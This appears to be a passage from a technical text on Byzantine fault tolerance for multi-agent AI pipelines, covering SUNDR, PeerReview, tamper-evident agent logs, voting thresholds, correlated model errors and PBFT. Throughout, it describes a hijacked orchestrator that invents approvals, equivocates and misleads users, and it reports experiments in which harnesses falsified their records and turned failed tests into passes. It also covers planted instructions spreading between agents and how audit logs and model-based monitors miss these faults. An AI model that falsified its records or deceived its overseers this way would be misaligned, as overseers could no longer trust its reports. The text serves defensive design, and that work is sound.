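In the simplest version of SUNDR, the server keeps a log of every operation, including reads. To read or change a file, a client downloads the whole log, checks every signature, and confirms that its own previous entry is still there. It then replays the log to work out the current files, adds its new entry, and signs the whole log, so each signature covers everything before it.

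MIT's *6.5840 2026 Lecture 19* (2026) illustrates this with an open-source project. User X creates a program file, user A patches a security hole in it, and user B announces the patch in a file called NEWS. If each user signed only individual files, the server could give user C the new announcement and the old program, both with valid signatures, and C would believe the program was safe. In SUNDR, B's signature also covers A's patch, so the server can't show C the announcement without the patch.

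The server can still hide both. C then sees a log with only X's entry, adds a signed read, and remembers having done so. Suppose the server later wants to show C the announcement after all. It has three ways to arrange the log, and none of them works:

| Log that the server shows C | Why C rejects it |
|---|---|
| X creates, A patches, B announces | C's own read is missing. |
| X creates, B announces, C reads | When C signed, only X's entry came before the read. |
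| X creates, C reads, B announces | When B signed, the log contained A's patch and no read by C. |

The server has forked B and C into two separate histories. It can keep adding to each, but from now on it can't show either user anything the other does. This guarantee, called fork consistency, means that a server that once hides one user's update from another must keep their histories separate forever or be caught.

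The example also shows why the log includes reads. If C had not signed a record of reading the old program, the server could present the full log the next day, and it would look as if C had not visited in between. C might remember that something was wrong but could not prove it to anyone.

A log that grows for ever is impractical, so the full version of SUNDR replaces it with version vectors. Each user signs the current state of their own files, together with a list of the latest version numbers they have seen from everyone. With users A, B and C and an honest server, the lists might develop like this:

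- A makes a change and signs 1 0 0.
- B sees A's change, makes another, and signs 1 1 0.
- C sees both, makes a third, and signs 1 1 1.

Each list is at least as large as the previous one in every position, so the lists can be put in order. If the server hides B's change from C, C signs 1 0 1 instead. That list can't be ordered with B's 1 1 0, because B's is larger in the second position and C's in the third. Neither user had seen the other's change. An honest server would have shown the earlier change to whoever signed later, so anyone who obtains both signed lists can prove that the server forked the two users.

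### Why one outside message exposes a fork

The server can still lie under fork consistency, but Li argues that nothing stronger is possible unless the users have some other trusted party online. Suppose A logs on, changes a file and logs off before B logs on. If B has no other way of knowing whether A was there, the server can discard A's change and show B exactly what B would have seen if A had stayed away. Better cryptography doesn't help, because B can't tell a signature the server has hidden from one A never made. In the previous section's terms, B on its own faces a non-observable fault.

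SUNDR can make the lie permanent, which makes it easy to expose. MIT suggests that one user email another to ask for an opinion on the latest update. If the recipient has never heard of the update and still can't see it, the server is cheating. Li's definition of fork consistency implies that if two users have each seen the other's latest operation, they have also seen all of each other's earlier operations in the same order, so they don't need to compare the whole log.

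The side channel can therefore be slow and carry very little data, as long as the server can't block or alter it. Li also proposes a "time stamp box", a trusted machine used only to update one file through SUNDR every five seconds. Users who all see its latest update know that the server can have hidden their changes from one another for no more than the last five seconds.

SUNDR is a good but imperfect match for AI pipelines. Its server only stores what others write, so without a user's key the worst it can do is hide things. An orchestrator also writes its own orders. If it tells every subagent the same lie, they will all see the same consistent log containing that lie and find no fork. Fork consistency protects against equivocation and hidden messages, which are only part of what a compromised orchestrator can do.

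SUNDR's clients also have to remember their own last entry, but pipelines often start a fresh copy of a subagent for each task, with no memory of earlier ones. The program that runs the subagent would have to store the last signed entry somewhere the orchestrator can't reach. That program should also check the signatures and version numbers, because ordinary code does this reliably and a language model might skip a step.

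### PeerReview's logs and witnesses

SUNDR catches a single server that shows its users different histories. PeerReview, the fault detector from the previous section, applies the same idea to every node in a system. Haeberlen and colleagues have each node keep its own log of the messages it sends and receives, along with its other inputs and outputs. Entry k has a sequence number sₖ, a type tₖ, some content cₖ, and a hash:

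hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ‖ sₖ ‖ tₖ ‖ H(cₖ))

H is a function that turns any data into a short fingerprint, and ‖ means that the items are joined. In a hash chain like this one, each hash depends on the one before it, so changing an old entry changes every later hash.

A node could still rewrite its whole log, so PeerReview makes it commit to the log with every message. The sender includes its latest sequence number and hash, signed, which the paper calls an authenticator. The receiver returns its own authenticator with the acknowledgement. If either node later produces a log that doesn't match the authenticator it sent, the other can prove it.

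A dishonest node might keep two logs, one for each node it is deceiving. To detect this, every node has witnesses, other nodes that audit it. Any node that receives an authenticator forwards it to the sender's witnesses. Periodically, a witness asks the node for the part of its log that connects the oldest of these authenticators to the newest. If the node has kept two logs, no single chain contains all the hashes it has signed, and the mismatched signatures prove it. In an example from Haeberlen and colleagues, a node stores a file for one client and tells another that it doesn't have the file. Both clients publish the authenticators they received, an auditor notices the inconsistency, and every other node can then check the evidence for itself.

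PeerReview calls a node exposed when there is proof against it. A node that ignores a message or refuses to hand over its log is only suspected, and the other nodes can stop dealing with it until it answers.

A node and its witnesses must include at least one correct node. Haeberlen and colleagues say that f + 1 auditors per node are enough, compared with the 3f + 1 replicas needed to hide faults from users altogether. That is considerably fewer, but detection only tells you that something has gone wrong, whereas the larger group would have kept working.

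Except for the witnesses' replay, which fails for the reasons given earlier, PeerReview's method carries over to an orchestrator built on a language model. Two signed hashes that don't fit in one chain prove a fault, whatever produced them. A witness for the upgrade pipeline could be a small conventional program that collects the orchestrator's signed orders, checks that they form a single log, and applies the rule of one server per job. It wouldn't need to understand the orders or predict what the orchestrator should have output.

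### What signed votes prove about culprits

When a group makes decisions by voting, signatures can identify several culprits at once. Suppose there are 3f + 1 replicas, and a decision requires signed votes from 2f + 1 of them. If two contradictory decisions turn up from the same round, each with enough votes, the two groups of voters must overlap in at least

2(2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1

replicas. A correct replica votes only once per round, so all of these are faulty. With four replicas, any two groups of three have at least two members in common, and an investigator can name them from the votes alone. Votes from different rounds are harder to judge, since a correct replica may have good reason to vote differently after a change of leader. The investigator then also needs the signed messages that justified the change.

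Like the single messages discussed earlier, signed votes can prove misbehavior but not honesty. Li makes this point about replicated servers that have split into two histories. A server that appears in both histories must be malicious, but one that appears in only one may be honest or may be a traitor that has not yet misbehaved. Signatures also don't show why a server or orchestrator misbehaved, so an orchestrator caught this way may have been hijacked or may simply have mixed up two jobs.

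### What detection costs

Collecting and forwarding evidence takes extra messages. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov prove how many are unavoidable in the worst case, for a system with more than f + 2 nodes and no known limit on delays. They count the messages that correct nodes send for each message of the original algorithm:

| Type of fault | Messages per original message | With f = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | f + 2 | 3 |
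| Omission | 3f + 4 | 7 |

Omission faults take more messages to detect because a missing message may still arrive, so there is no self-contained proof of an omission. If all correct nodes must also agree on whom they suspect, and half or more of the nodes may be faulty, the number rises to (n − 1)² per original message, or 81 with ten nodes. In the worst case, a false suspicion can arise after every message, and every node must be told each time.

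The upgrade pipeline has four nodes, so with f = 1 the basic results apply. If a job takes 20 messages, detecting commission faults would bring the total to about 60 in the worst case, and detecting omissions to about 140. The extra messages hardly matter for agents that spend seconds or minutes on each step, and a PeerReview authenticator takes up only 156 bytes. The delay matters more, because a deployer that needs evidence before it installs anything has to pause until the evidence arrives.

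If PeerReview must detect every fault, the number of messages grows with the square of the number of nodes, which limits it to a few hundred nodes. If the designers accept a small chance of missing a fault, the growth is logarithmic.

### The logs that AI agents keep now

Current agent software falls far short of this. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 16 agent frameworks. These records are written by the harness, the program that runs a model and calls tools for it. An outsider could not check the record in any of the 16 without trusting the harness. At best, the harness kept a log that it could only add entries to.

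A hash chain shows only that nobody has changed a record since it was written, so it would not reveal that the harness had written a false one. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the coding tool aider and then made aider falsify its records as it ran. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never written in another 14. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

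Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a proof that applies to any log with a single author, using the same reasoning as for the three generals. In one scenario, an agent sends two emails, both with permission. In another, it also sends a third without permission and leaves it out of the log. The two logs are identical, and their signatures and hash chains are equally valid, so no method that relies on the log alone can certify that every email had permission. An auditor needs a record from a second writer that the agent doesn't control, such as the mail gateway that every message must pass through.

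Dai and colleagues tested such a second writer. Their ledger sits outside the harness and records all traffic between the harness and the model, the processes that run and the files that change. Comparing the ledger with the harness's own record exposed all 28 falsifications. In a stricter test, with all the rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. It also exposed a fault that nobody had planted in SWE-agent, a widely used harness, which sometimes rejects a reply from the model and records neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of its 28 runs with one of the models.

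One experiment is especially close to the deployer's situation. In 14 runs, Dai and colleagues had the harness deceive the model as well, by changing any failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the record of messages. The record therefore contained the same false result and couldn't expose it. But the ledger also included the test program's exit code, which showed whether the tests had really passed, and this exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed. A deployer that could read the exit code wouldn't have to rely on the orchestrator's report of the test results.

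The comparison with a second record should be mechanical, because asking another language model to read the log is a weak substitute. In *Hearsay*, the best of the three model readers flagged 49% of carefully altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals.

### Keeping a copy out of reach

The sole owner of a log can also keep two versions of it, as in SUNDR. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that records each action of an agent, including who delegated it and with what authority. The system groups the entries into batches and publishes a hash of each batch on a public blockchain. In a test with forked logs, comparing the branches with the published hashes detected every fork, while hash chains alone detected none because each branch was internally consistent.

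That perfect score is unsurprising, because two different logs will always have different hashes. But it does confirm Li's argument that the comparison needs something independent of the log's owner. The published hash serves the same purpose as the email between SUNDR users. The overhead is also small. Recording an event typically took about 48 microseconds, and Bindschaedler and colleagues put the cost of publishing the hashes at $2.30 per 100,000 events.

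The log doesn't need a blockchain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which keeps its log of agents' permissions on a separate machine, suggests storing the latest hash in a file store that prevents overwriting or in a public transparency log. Without an outside copy of the hash, somebody with enough privileges could rewrite the entire log undetected. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly notes that when one organisation runs both the agents and the log, outsiders still have to trust that organisation. This may be acceptable for a pipeline within one company, provided the orchestrator doesn't have access to the log's storage.

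None of these systems can record an action that never reaches the recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their design, and add that entries written after an attacker takes over the machine may be false. *Bounded Agents* reduces the first problem by having the infrastructure log the evidence for an action before allowing the action to run. This guarantees a record of every action only if agents can't bypass the infrastructure, so they must not hold passwords or keys that would let them act directly.

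### The upgrade pipeline with better evidence

These results suggest three additions to the running example: a request signed by the user, a link between the coder and the deployer, and a shared log. How these would work in a pipeline is an inference from those results.

The signed request helps the most. Suppose the user signs the text "Job 17: upgrade the library on the test server, and don't touch the customer database", and the deployer refuses to act without it. The orchestrator has to pass on the whole request, because the signature won't match if any part is missing. If the orchestrator orders an installation on production, the deployer reads "test server" in the request and refuses. The signed request turns the invented approval from a non-observable fault into a violation that the deployer can detect, and can prove to others if the orchestrator has signed its order.

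In an example from Zhao, a company's policy lets an agent email a document only if a person has approved sending that document to that recipient. A general approval of "emails" would let the agent send anything. The user's signature should likewise cover the job number, the server, the exact version of the library and an expiry date, or the orchestrator could reuse last month's approval for production. The deployer must also get the user's public key from whoever set up the pipeline, because the orchestrator could substitute its own key.

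The user must also sign somewhere the orchestrator can't reach. Zhao describes a case in which an agent's chat window recorded that a user had confirmed an email, but the server that issues permissions had no record of the confirmation. The chat window's record was evidence only that something had happened in that window. If our user approves production by clicking a button in the orchestrator's interface, and the interface holds the signing key, a hijacked orchestrator may be able to click the button itself.

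The link between the coder and the deployer helps when there is no signed request, or when the request leaves something open. Before it installs anything, the deployer sends the coder its signed order from the orchestrator and asks for the coder's. If one order names production and the other names the test server, they have proof that the orchestrator is faulty. They still don't know which server the user wanted, so the safe response is to stop and alert a person. A compromised coder can't frame the orchestrator, because it can't forge the orchestrator's signature, but it can refuse to answer. The deployer then has to choose between installing without the evidence and letting the coder block every installation.

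With a shared log, the agents don't need a link between every pair. The orchestrator writes all its orders to the log, and the subagents obey only the orders they find there. It would be best to keep the log on a machine that the orchestrator doesn't control and to let the user write to it directly, which also gives the user's request a second route to the deployer. If the orchestrator has to host the log, it can show the coder and the deployer different versions, as the SUNDR server did with B and C. The two subagents would then need to compare their latest hashes by some other route before each installation, because a later check would expose the orchestrator too late to protect the customers.

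| What the orchestrator does | User-signed request | Coder–deployer link | Shared log outside the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents an approval for production | Deployer refuses | No help if both hear the same lie | No help, unless the user writes to the log |
| Leaves out the user's limits | Deployer can read them in the request | Helps only if the coder received them | Helps if the user's request is in the log |
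| Names different servers to coder and deployer | Deployer refuses production | Proves the fault | Proves the fault |
| Withholds the user's request | Deployer does nothing | Helps only if the coder has the request | Helps if the user writes to the log |
| Misleads the user into approving production | No help | No help | No help beforehand, but may help an investigation |

The last row is the hardest to deal with. A hijacked orchestrator could tell the user that the test server is down and that the upgrade is urgent and harmless. If the user believes this and signs, the deployer will find a valid signature, the right version and the right server. Zhao warns that neither a confirmation nor a formal grant of permission shows what the person understood. Designers can make such deception harder by having a separate program, which takes no text from the orchestrator, show the user what they are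 about to sign, such as "Install version 4.2 on the production server, which customers are using now."

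## How many agents are needed and how independent they must be

Signatures and logs can expose a faulty orchestrator or subagent, but a system that must keep working despite the fault needs enough non-faulty nodes to outvote the faulty ones. For unsigned messages, Lamport and colleagues calculated the minimum number needed and gave an algorithm that works with exactly that number.

### Four generals and one traitor

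The algorithm, OM(f), takes its name from "oral messages" and tolerates f traitors. For four generals, one of whom may be a traitor, it has three steps:

1. The commander sends an order to each of the three lieutenants.
2. Each lieutenant tells the other two which order he received.
3. Each lieutenant now has three reports, including his own order, and obeys the majority. He treats a missing message as "retreat", and he also retreats if there is no majority.

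Suppose the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but Lieutenant 3 is a traitor and tells the other two that he was ordered to retreat. Lieutenants 1 and 2 each have two reports of "attack" and one of "retreat", so both attack, as IC2 requires.

Suppose the commander is the traitor, and he sends "attack" to Lieutenants 1 and 3 but "retreat" to Lieutenant 2. He is the only traitor, so the lieutenants all pass on their orders truthfully. Each ends up with two orders to attack and one to retreat, so they all attack. If the commander had sent three different orders, the lieutenants would all have held the same three, found no majority and retreated together, so IC1 holds in both cases.

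With only three generals, each lieutenant has two reports and can't break a tie. A fourth general provides a third report that breaks it, but the lieutenants still can't tell who lied. Lieutenant 1 receives the same reports whether Lieutenant 3 misreported his order or the commander really told Lieutenant 3 to retreat. So OM(1) masks the fault but leaves the traitor in place for the next order.

Handling two traitors takes a longer procedure, because a traitorous lieutenant can give each colleague a different account of his order and leave the loyal lieutenants with different lists. OM(f) therefore has each lieutenant pass on his order as if he were the commander, using OM(f − 1) among the lieutenants. If the real commander is a traitor, at most f − 1 of the lieutenants are. There are at least 3f lieutenants, more than OM(f − 1) needs, so the loyal ones agree on what each lieutenant reported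 and reach the same majority. If the commander is loyal, all f traitors may be lieutenants. Lamport and colleagues prove separately that the loyal lieutenants still receive one another's reports correctly, and that those reports form a majority.

The number of messages grows quickly:

| Generals | Traitors tolerated | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 + 3×2 = 9 |
| 7 | 2 | 6 + 6×5 + 6×5×4 = 156 |
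| 10 | 3 | 9 + 9×8 + 9×8×7 + 9×8×7×6 = 3,609 |

The formula in the 1982 paper, (n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − f − 1), gives only the number of messages in the last and largest round, which is 120 of the 156 for seven generals. The algorithm also takes f + 1 rounds, and Fischer and Lynch proved that no algorithm can guarantee agreement in fewer. The burden on AI agents is smaller than it looks, since ordinary code can relay and count the reports without calling a model.

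### Why 3f generals are too few

Lamport and colleagues prove that no algorithm can work with fewer than 3f + 1 generals by showing that such an algorithm would also solve the three-general problem, which has no solution. Suppose an algorithm for six generals tolerated two traitors. Three generals could then run it by each playing two of the six parts. The real commander would play the commander and one lieutenant, and the other two generals would play two lieutenants each.

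If one of the three is a traitor, that traitor plays at most two of the six parts, which the algorithm can tolerate. All the parts that loyal generals play therefore arrive at the same order, and each loyal general obeys it. Three generals would then have coped with one traitor, which is impossible, so the six-general algorithm can't exist. For other values of f, each of the three generals plays up to f parts, and the same argument rules out any group of 3f or fewer.

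Rough agreement requires as many agents as exact agreement. Suppose the lieutenants only had to attack within ten minutes of one another, and three generals could manage that despite a traitor. The commander could then send "1:00" to mean attack and "2:00" to mean retreat. A lieutenant who settled on a time of 1:10 or earlier would attack, and one who settled on 1:50 or later would retreat. A lieutenant with a time in between would ask the other lieutenant and copy his decision, or retreat if the other had not decided. Two loyal lieutenants' times would never be more than ten minutes apart, so they could not make opposite decisions. The three generals would then have reached exact agreement despite a traitor, which is impossible. Likewise, agents that need to agree on a budget only to within ten dollars still need 3f + 1 nodes if their messages are unsigned.

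### Which number answers which question

The bound of 3f + 1 applies to reaching agreement under particular conditions. Other tasks and conditions call for smaller numbers:

| Task | Number needed | With f = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a result | f + 1 matching replies | 2 |
| Outvote faulty copies, given the same trustworthy input | 2f + 1 copies | 3 |
| Agree on an input when messages are unsigned | 3f + 1 nodes | 4 |
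| Agree when messages may take any amount of time, even if signed | 3f + 1 nodes | 4 |
| Agree when trusted hardware prevents equivocation | 2f + 1 nodes | 3 |

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes a protocol for replicated services in which a client accepts a result once it has f + 1 matching replies. Because at most f replicas are faulty, at least one of those replies comes from a sound replica.

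Outvoting f faulty copies takes f + 1 sound ones, or 2f + 1 in total. As in the altimeter example, this works only if all the sound copies receive the same input. If the source might send different inputs to different copies, the copies first have to agree on one input, and that takes 3f + 1 nodes when messages are unsigned.

Signatures remove the requirement that n be greater than 3f only when messages also arrive within a known time. Castro and Liskov explain that a node can't wait for more than n − f replies, because the faulty nodes may never answer. But the silent nodes may be correct but slow, in which case f of the replies received are from faulty nodes. The remaining n − 2f replies have to outnumber those f, so n must be greater than 3f. With four nodes and one fault, a node waits for three replies, at least two of which come from correct nodes. With three nodes it can wait for only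 two, and one of those may come from the faulty node.

Tolerating two faults takes seven nodes, so adding a fifth or sixth node to a group of four doesn't let it tolerate a second fault. Castro and Liskov note that nodes beyond 3f + 1 only slow their system down. When messages are unsigned, f must also include failed connections because, as Lamport and colleagues point out, a failed connection looks just like a failed processor.

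### Trusted components

The last row of the table depends on a trusted component, a small part of each machine that keeps working correctly even when an attacker controls the rest. *Vivisecting the Dissection* (Bessani, Correia and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to use one against a leader that equivocates.

One way is for the component to certify each of the leader's statements and number them consecutively, while the followers process them strictly in order. Suppose the leader certifies two conflicting orders as numbers 47 and 55. A follower cannot accept number 55 until it has processed number 47, so it either finds the conflict at 55 or, if it never receives number 47, stops after 46.

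The other way is to make conflicting statements impossible. The component issues only one certificate for each defined purpose, such as "the request in position 12". A follower can then accept a certified statement without comparing it with anything else. The component has to be slightly more complicated, because it must implement some of the protocol's rules.

Either method fails if an attacker can compromise the component. Bessani and colleagues therefore say that the component must be validated, have sole control of the resources it depends on, and resist tampering, including through its own interface.

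Gupta and colleagues argued that systems with only 2f + 1 replicas can leave a client waiting forever. In such a system, f + 1 replicas can commit a request, but f of them may be faulty and never reply, so the client may receive only one of the f + 1 replies it needs. Bessani and colleagues responded that this problem comes from the way many protocols distribute requests, also affects some systems without trusted components, and can be fixed without adding replicas.

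An AI pipeline could use a small gateway program in the same role, though this is an inference. Every order from the orchestrator would pass through the gateway, which would certify only one server name per job. This would stop the orchestrator from telling the coder "test server" and the deployer "production", but the gateway would still certify "production" if the orchestrator told everyone that.

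### What to copy

With one orchestrator and three subagents, the upgrade pipeline has the four agents that 3f + 1 requires for one fault. If the subagents could message one another, they could run OM(1) on the server's name and be sure of agreeing on it. But the coder, the tester and the deployer do different jobs, so two of them cannot outvote the third's work as they could if all three did the same job.

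Suppose the designer adds two more deployers, and a gate carries out an installation only if at least two of the three request it. This protects the user if one deployer misreads its orders, but not if the orchestrator invents an approval. Adding more deployers would not help, because all those working correctly would receive the same false statement and request the installation.

Protecting against a bad orchestrator requires several copies of the orchestrator. The user would send the request directly to each copy, and the deployer would act only when f + 1 of them sent matching orders. For f = 1, three copies are enough if the user's request is their only input. If they also read web pages, a malicious site could show each copy a different page. The copies would then need the larger number from the table to agree on what the page contained, and the page they agreed on might still contain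 planted instructions.

Sound copies must also issue matching orders. Castro and Liskov require replicas to be deterministic and to start in the same state, but two language models, or even two runs of one model, may word the same order differently. The deployer could have each copy fill in a form and compare only the fields, such as the server and the version number, instead of the wording.

### How much independence matters

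These thresholds describe what happens when at most f nodes are faulty. They don't estimate how often more than f will fail, which depends on whether the failures have common causes. Castro and Liskov write, "We assume independent node failures," and add that for this to hold under attack, each node should run a different version of the service and the operating system, and have its own root password and administrator.

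A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose each of four copies fails on 5% of jobs, independently of the others. The chance that two or more fail on the same job, which is more than the group can tolerate, is

1 − 0.95⁴ − 4 × 0.05 × 0.95³ ≈ 1.4%

Now add a shared cause, such as a misleading web page, that makes all the copies fail together on 3% of jobs. The chance rises to 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.014, or about 4.4%. More copies help much less than they would without the shared cause:

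| Copies | Faults tolerated | Too many fail, independent causes only | Too many fail, with a 3% shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.4% | 4.4% |
| 7 | 2 | 0.4% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 3 | 0.1% | 3.1% |

Adding copies never brings the last column below 3%. A designer with four copies would gain more from halving the probability of the shared cause than from adding six more copies.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

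Software engineers once hoped to get independence by having separate teams write the same program, a method called N-version programming. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for the part of an anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared their results with those of a program that had already passed several million.

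The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, whereas independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 126. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The shared mistakes were often subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined first all involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher does not explain them. The two researchers suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others for everyone.

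Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The original paper rejected independence only for the application it tested. It concluded that a system of several versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that the method never works. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme levels of reliability the most critical systems need.

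### Do different AI models fail independently?

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents as the programmers, using the original specification. Combining 23 models, running in five coding tools, with three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the acceptance test. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the errors came from weak points in the specification, although Knight and Leveson had thought that none of their shared faults did. If the new finding is right, a vague task description from a user is a likely cause of shared failures in an AI pipeline, because every copy of the agent receives it.

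Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs and found that a group failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 times for a single program. Of the 17,296 groups, 11,844 never failed. But by a rough calculation from the paper's totals, the average group would have failed less than once in the million tests if the programs had failed independently.

Voting suffers most when wrong answers match, because a rule that accepts f + 1 matching replies will then accept a wrong one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

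Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The measured correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time. People often disagree about these sentences too, so the correlation may be lower on tasks with clearer answers.

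The obvious remedy is to choose models from different developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how much this helps when two models check the same claims. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, they both accept a given false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

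In one test, they read the models' judgements from internal activity and found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. Shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims, and rose slightly with another way of reading the models. The formula shows why the gain is limited. If two checkers are each wrong 5% of the time, their shared error rate would be 0.25% if they were independent, but it is 2.0% at a correlation of 0.36 and still 1.5% at 0.26. Gorbett and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of the checkers matters more than which families they come from.

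Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often every model fails on the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the rate that the pairwise correlations would suggest. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. Any system that chooses one of the models' answers, by voting or otherwise, fails on all 17 problems, just as adding copies could not remove the 3% floor in the earlier calculation.

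### When a compromise spreads

These experiments measured honest mistakes. An attacker looks for shared weaknesses, so failures may be much more correlated under attack. A blog post that reviews Castro and Liskov's *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, and has the same title, calls it a big assumption that a bug or an intruder will affect no more than a third of the nodes. Identical replicas contain the same bugs and process the same requests in the same state, so they are likely to hit a bug together. An intruder who has broken into one replica can try the same technique or password on the next.

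An attacker can also compromise AI agents through the messages they read from one another. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, warns that a compromised subagent can exploit the trust between agents to spread malicious instructions throughout the network. Even the reports that sound agents exchange to reach agreement could carry the attack. Limiting these reports to fixed fields, such as a server name chosen from a list of two, would leave much less room for instructions than free text does.

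The number of faulty replicas can grow during a job, but the designer sets the limit, f, beforehand. Castro and Liskov's guarantees hold if no more than f replicas are faulty at the same time. If an attacker takes over one replica each week and nobody repairs them, a group of four exceeds its limit of one in the second week. Starting fresh replicas for every job would remove instructions left in an agent's memory, but it would not help if the new replicas then read the same planted page.

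### A proposal to use Byzantine fault tolerance for AI safety

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose that critical AI systems run 3f + 1 models or other AI modules in parallel and act only on what enough of them agree on. They recommend modules with different designs, training data, hardware and vendors. The paper gives examples of possible uses but no experiments.

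In an example from deVadoss and Artzt, four of a self-driving car's five modules classify an object on the road as a plastic bag, one classifies it as a person, and the car drives on. They present this as the majority correcting a mistake, but the car would also have driven on if the lone module had been right. They acknowledge elsewhere that a majority can miss a danger that only one module detects, and suggest requiring unanimity for extremely sensitive actions. Unanimity would suit a production upgrade, where waiting usually does little harm, though any one faulty module could then block every upgrade.

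The proposal protects well against a single module that fails by itself. It is weaker against the attack in the running example, because all the modules receive the same input. If that input contains planted instructions, or an orchestrator's false claim of approval, all four modules may vote for the wrong action even if none is faulty. deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge that the guarantee is void if a single flaw can affect more than f modules, and that modules with the same bias could consistently agree on a bad decision. They propose using diverse modules to address shared flaws, but measurements by Gorbett and colleagues suggest that choosing models from different families will not provide enough diversity.

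A component that isn't a language model may be a better source of diversity. deVadoss and Artzt mention the Space Shuttle, which had four computers running the same software and a fifth with independently written software in case a bug affected all four. They suggest putting a simple rule-based system alongside neural networks for the same reason. In the upgrade pipeline, a short program could take over the deployer's check of its orders against the user's signed request. The program might have bugs, but it never reads web pages, so instructions planted in one can't make it approve a bad order.

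## Replacing a faulty coordinator

Running several orchestrators on every job and comparing their orders multiplies the work. Many replicated services instead let one node lead while the others check it and replace it if it fails. The best-known protocol of this kind is Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance (PBFT), by Castro and Liskov.

### Agreement under one leader

PBFT tolerates one fault with four replicas, numbered 0 to 3. One replica is the leader, which the paper calls the primary, and the other three are backups. A view is the period during which one replica leads. Replica v mod 4 leads view v, so every replica can compute the next leader in advance.

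The replicas have to execute the same requests in the same order, or their copies of the data will drift apart. The leader chooses the order. If it makes a request number 12, the protocol works like this:

1. The client signs the request and sends it to the leader.
2. In the pre-prepare phase, the leader sends the backups a signed message that assigns number 12 to the request. A backup accepts the assignment if the signatures are valid, the view is the current one, and it has not already accepted a different request as number 12 in this view.
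3. In the prepare phase, each backup that accepts the assignment tells all the other replicas. A replica has "prepared" the request once it holds the leader's assignment and matching messages from two backups, which may include itself.
4. In the commit phase, each replica that has prepared the request tells all the others. Once a replica has three commit messages, including its own, it executes the request in its turn and replies directly to the client.
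5. The client accepts the result when two replicas have sent the same one.

The client's signature stops the leader from inventing or altering a request. The checks in the pre-prepare phase stop it from giving one backup two requests with the same number. Backups also reject numbers that are too far ahead, because a faulty leader could otherwise use up the available numbers by choosing a very large one.

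The prepare phase protects against equivocation. Suppose replica 0 is a faulty leader that sends replicas 1 and 2 a message assigning number 12 to request A, but sends replica 3 a message assigning it to request B. Replicas 1 and 2 confirm A, so A has the support of three replicas, counting the leader. Replica 3 sees support for B only from the leader and itself, so it doesn't prepare B. The leader can't get both requests prepared under the same number, because any two groups of three replicas share a non-faulty one, which confirms only one request per number. A group large enough to guarantee this overlap is called a quorum, and it has 2f + 1 members.

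The commit phase protects the agreement if the leader changes. Without it, replica 1 might execute A before any other sound replica had prepared it. A new leader that didn't hear from replica 1 could then give number 12 to B. Requiring three commit messages prevents this, because at least two come from sound replicas that have prepared A, and any three replicas include at least one of those two.

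Suppose replica 0 now sends its commit message only to replica 1. Replica 1 has three commit messages and executes A, while replica 2 has only two and keeps waiting. Replica 3 hasn't prepared A. The next leader has to bring replicas 2 and 3 up to date without losing or changing A.

### How a view change works

A backup starts a timer when it receives a valid request that it hasn't executed. If the leader ignores a client's request, the client sends it to all replicas. The backups forward it to the leader and start their timers, so the leader can't block a request by withholding it from the backups.

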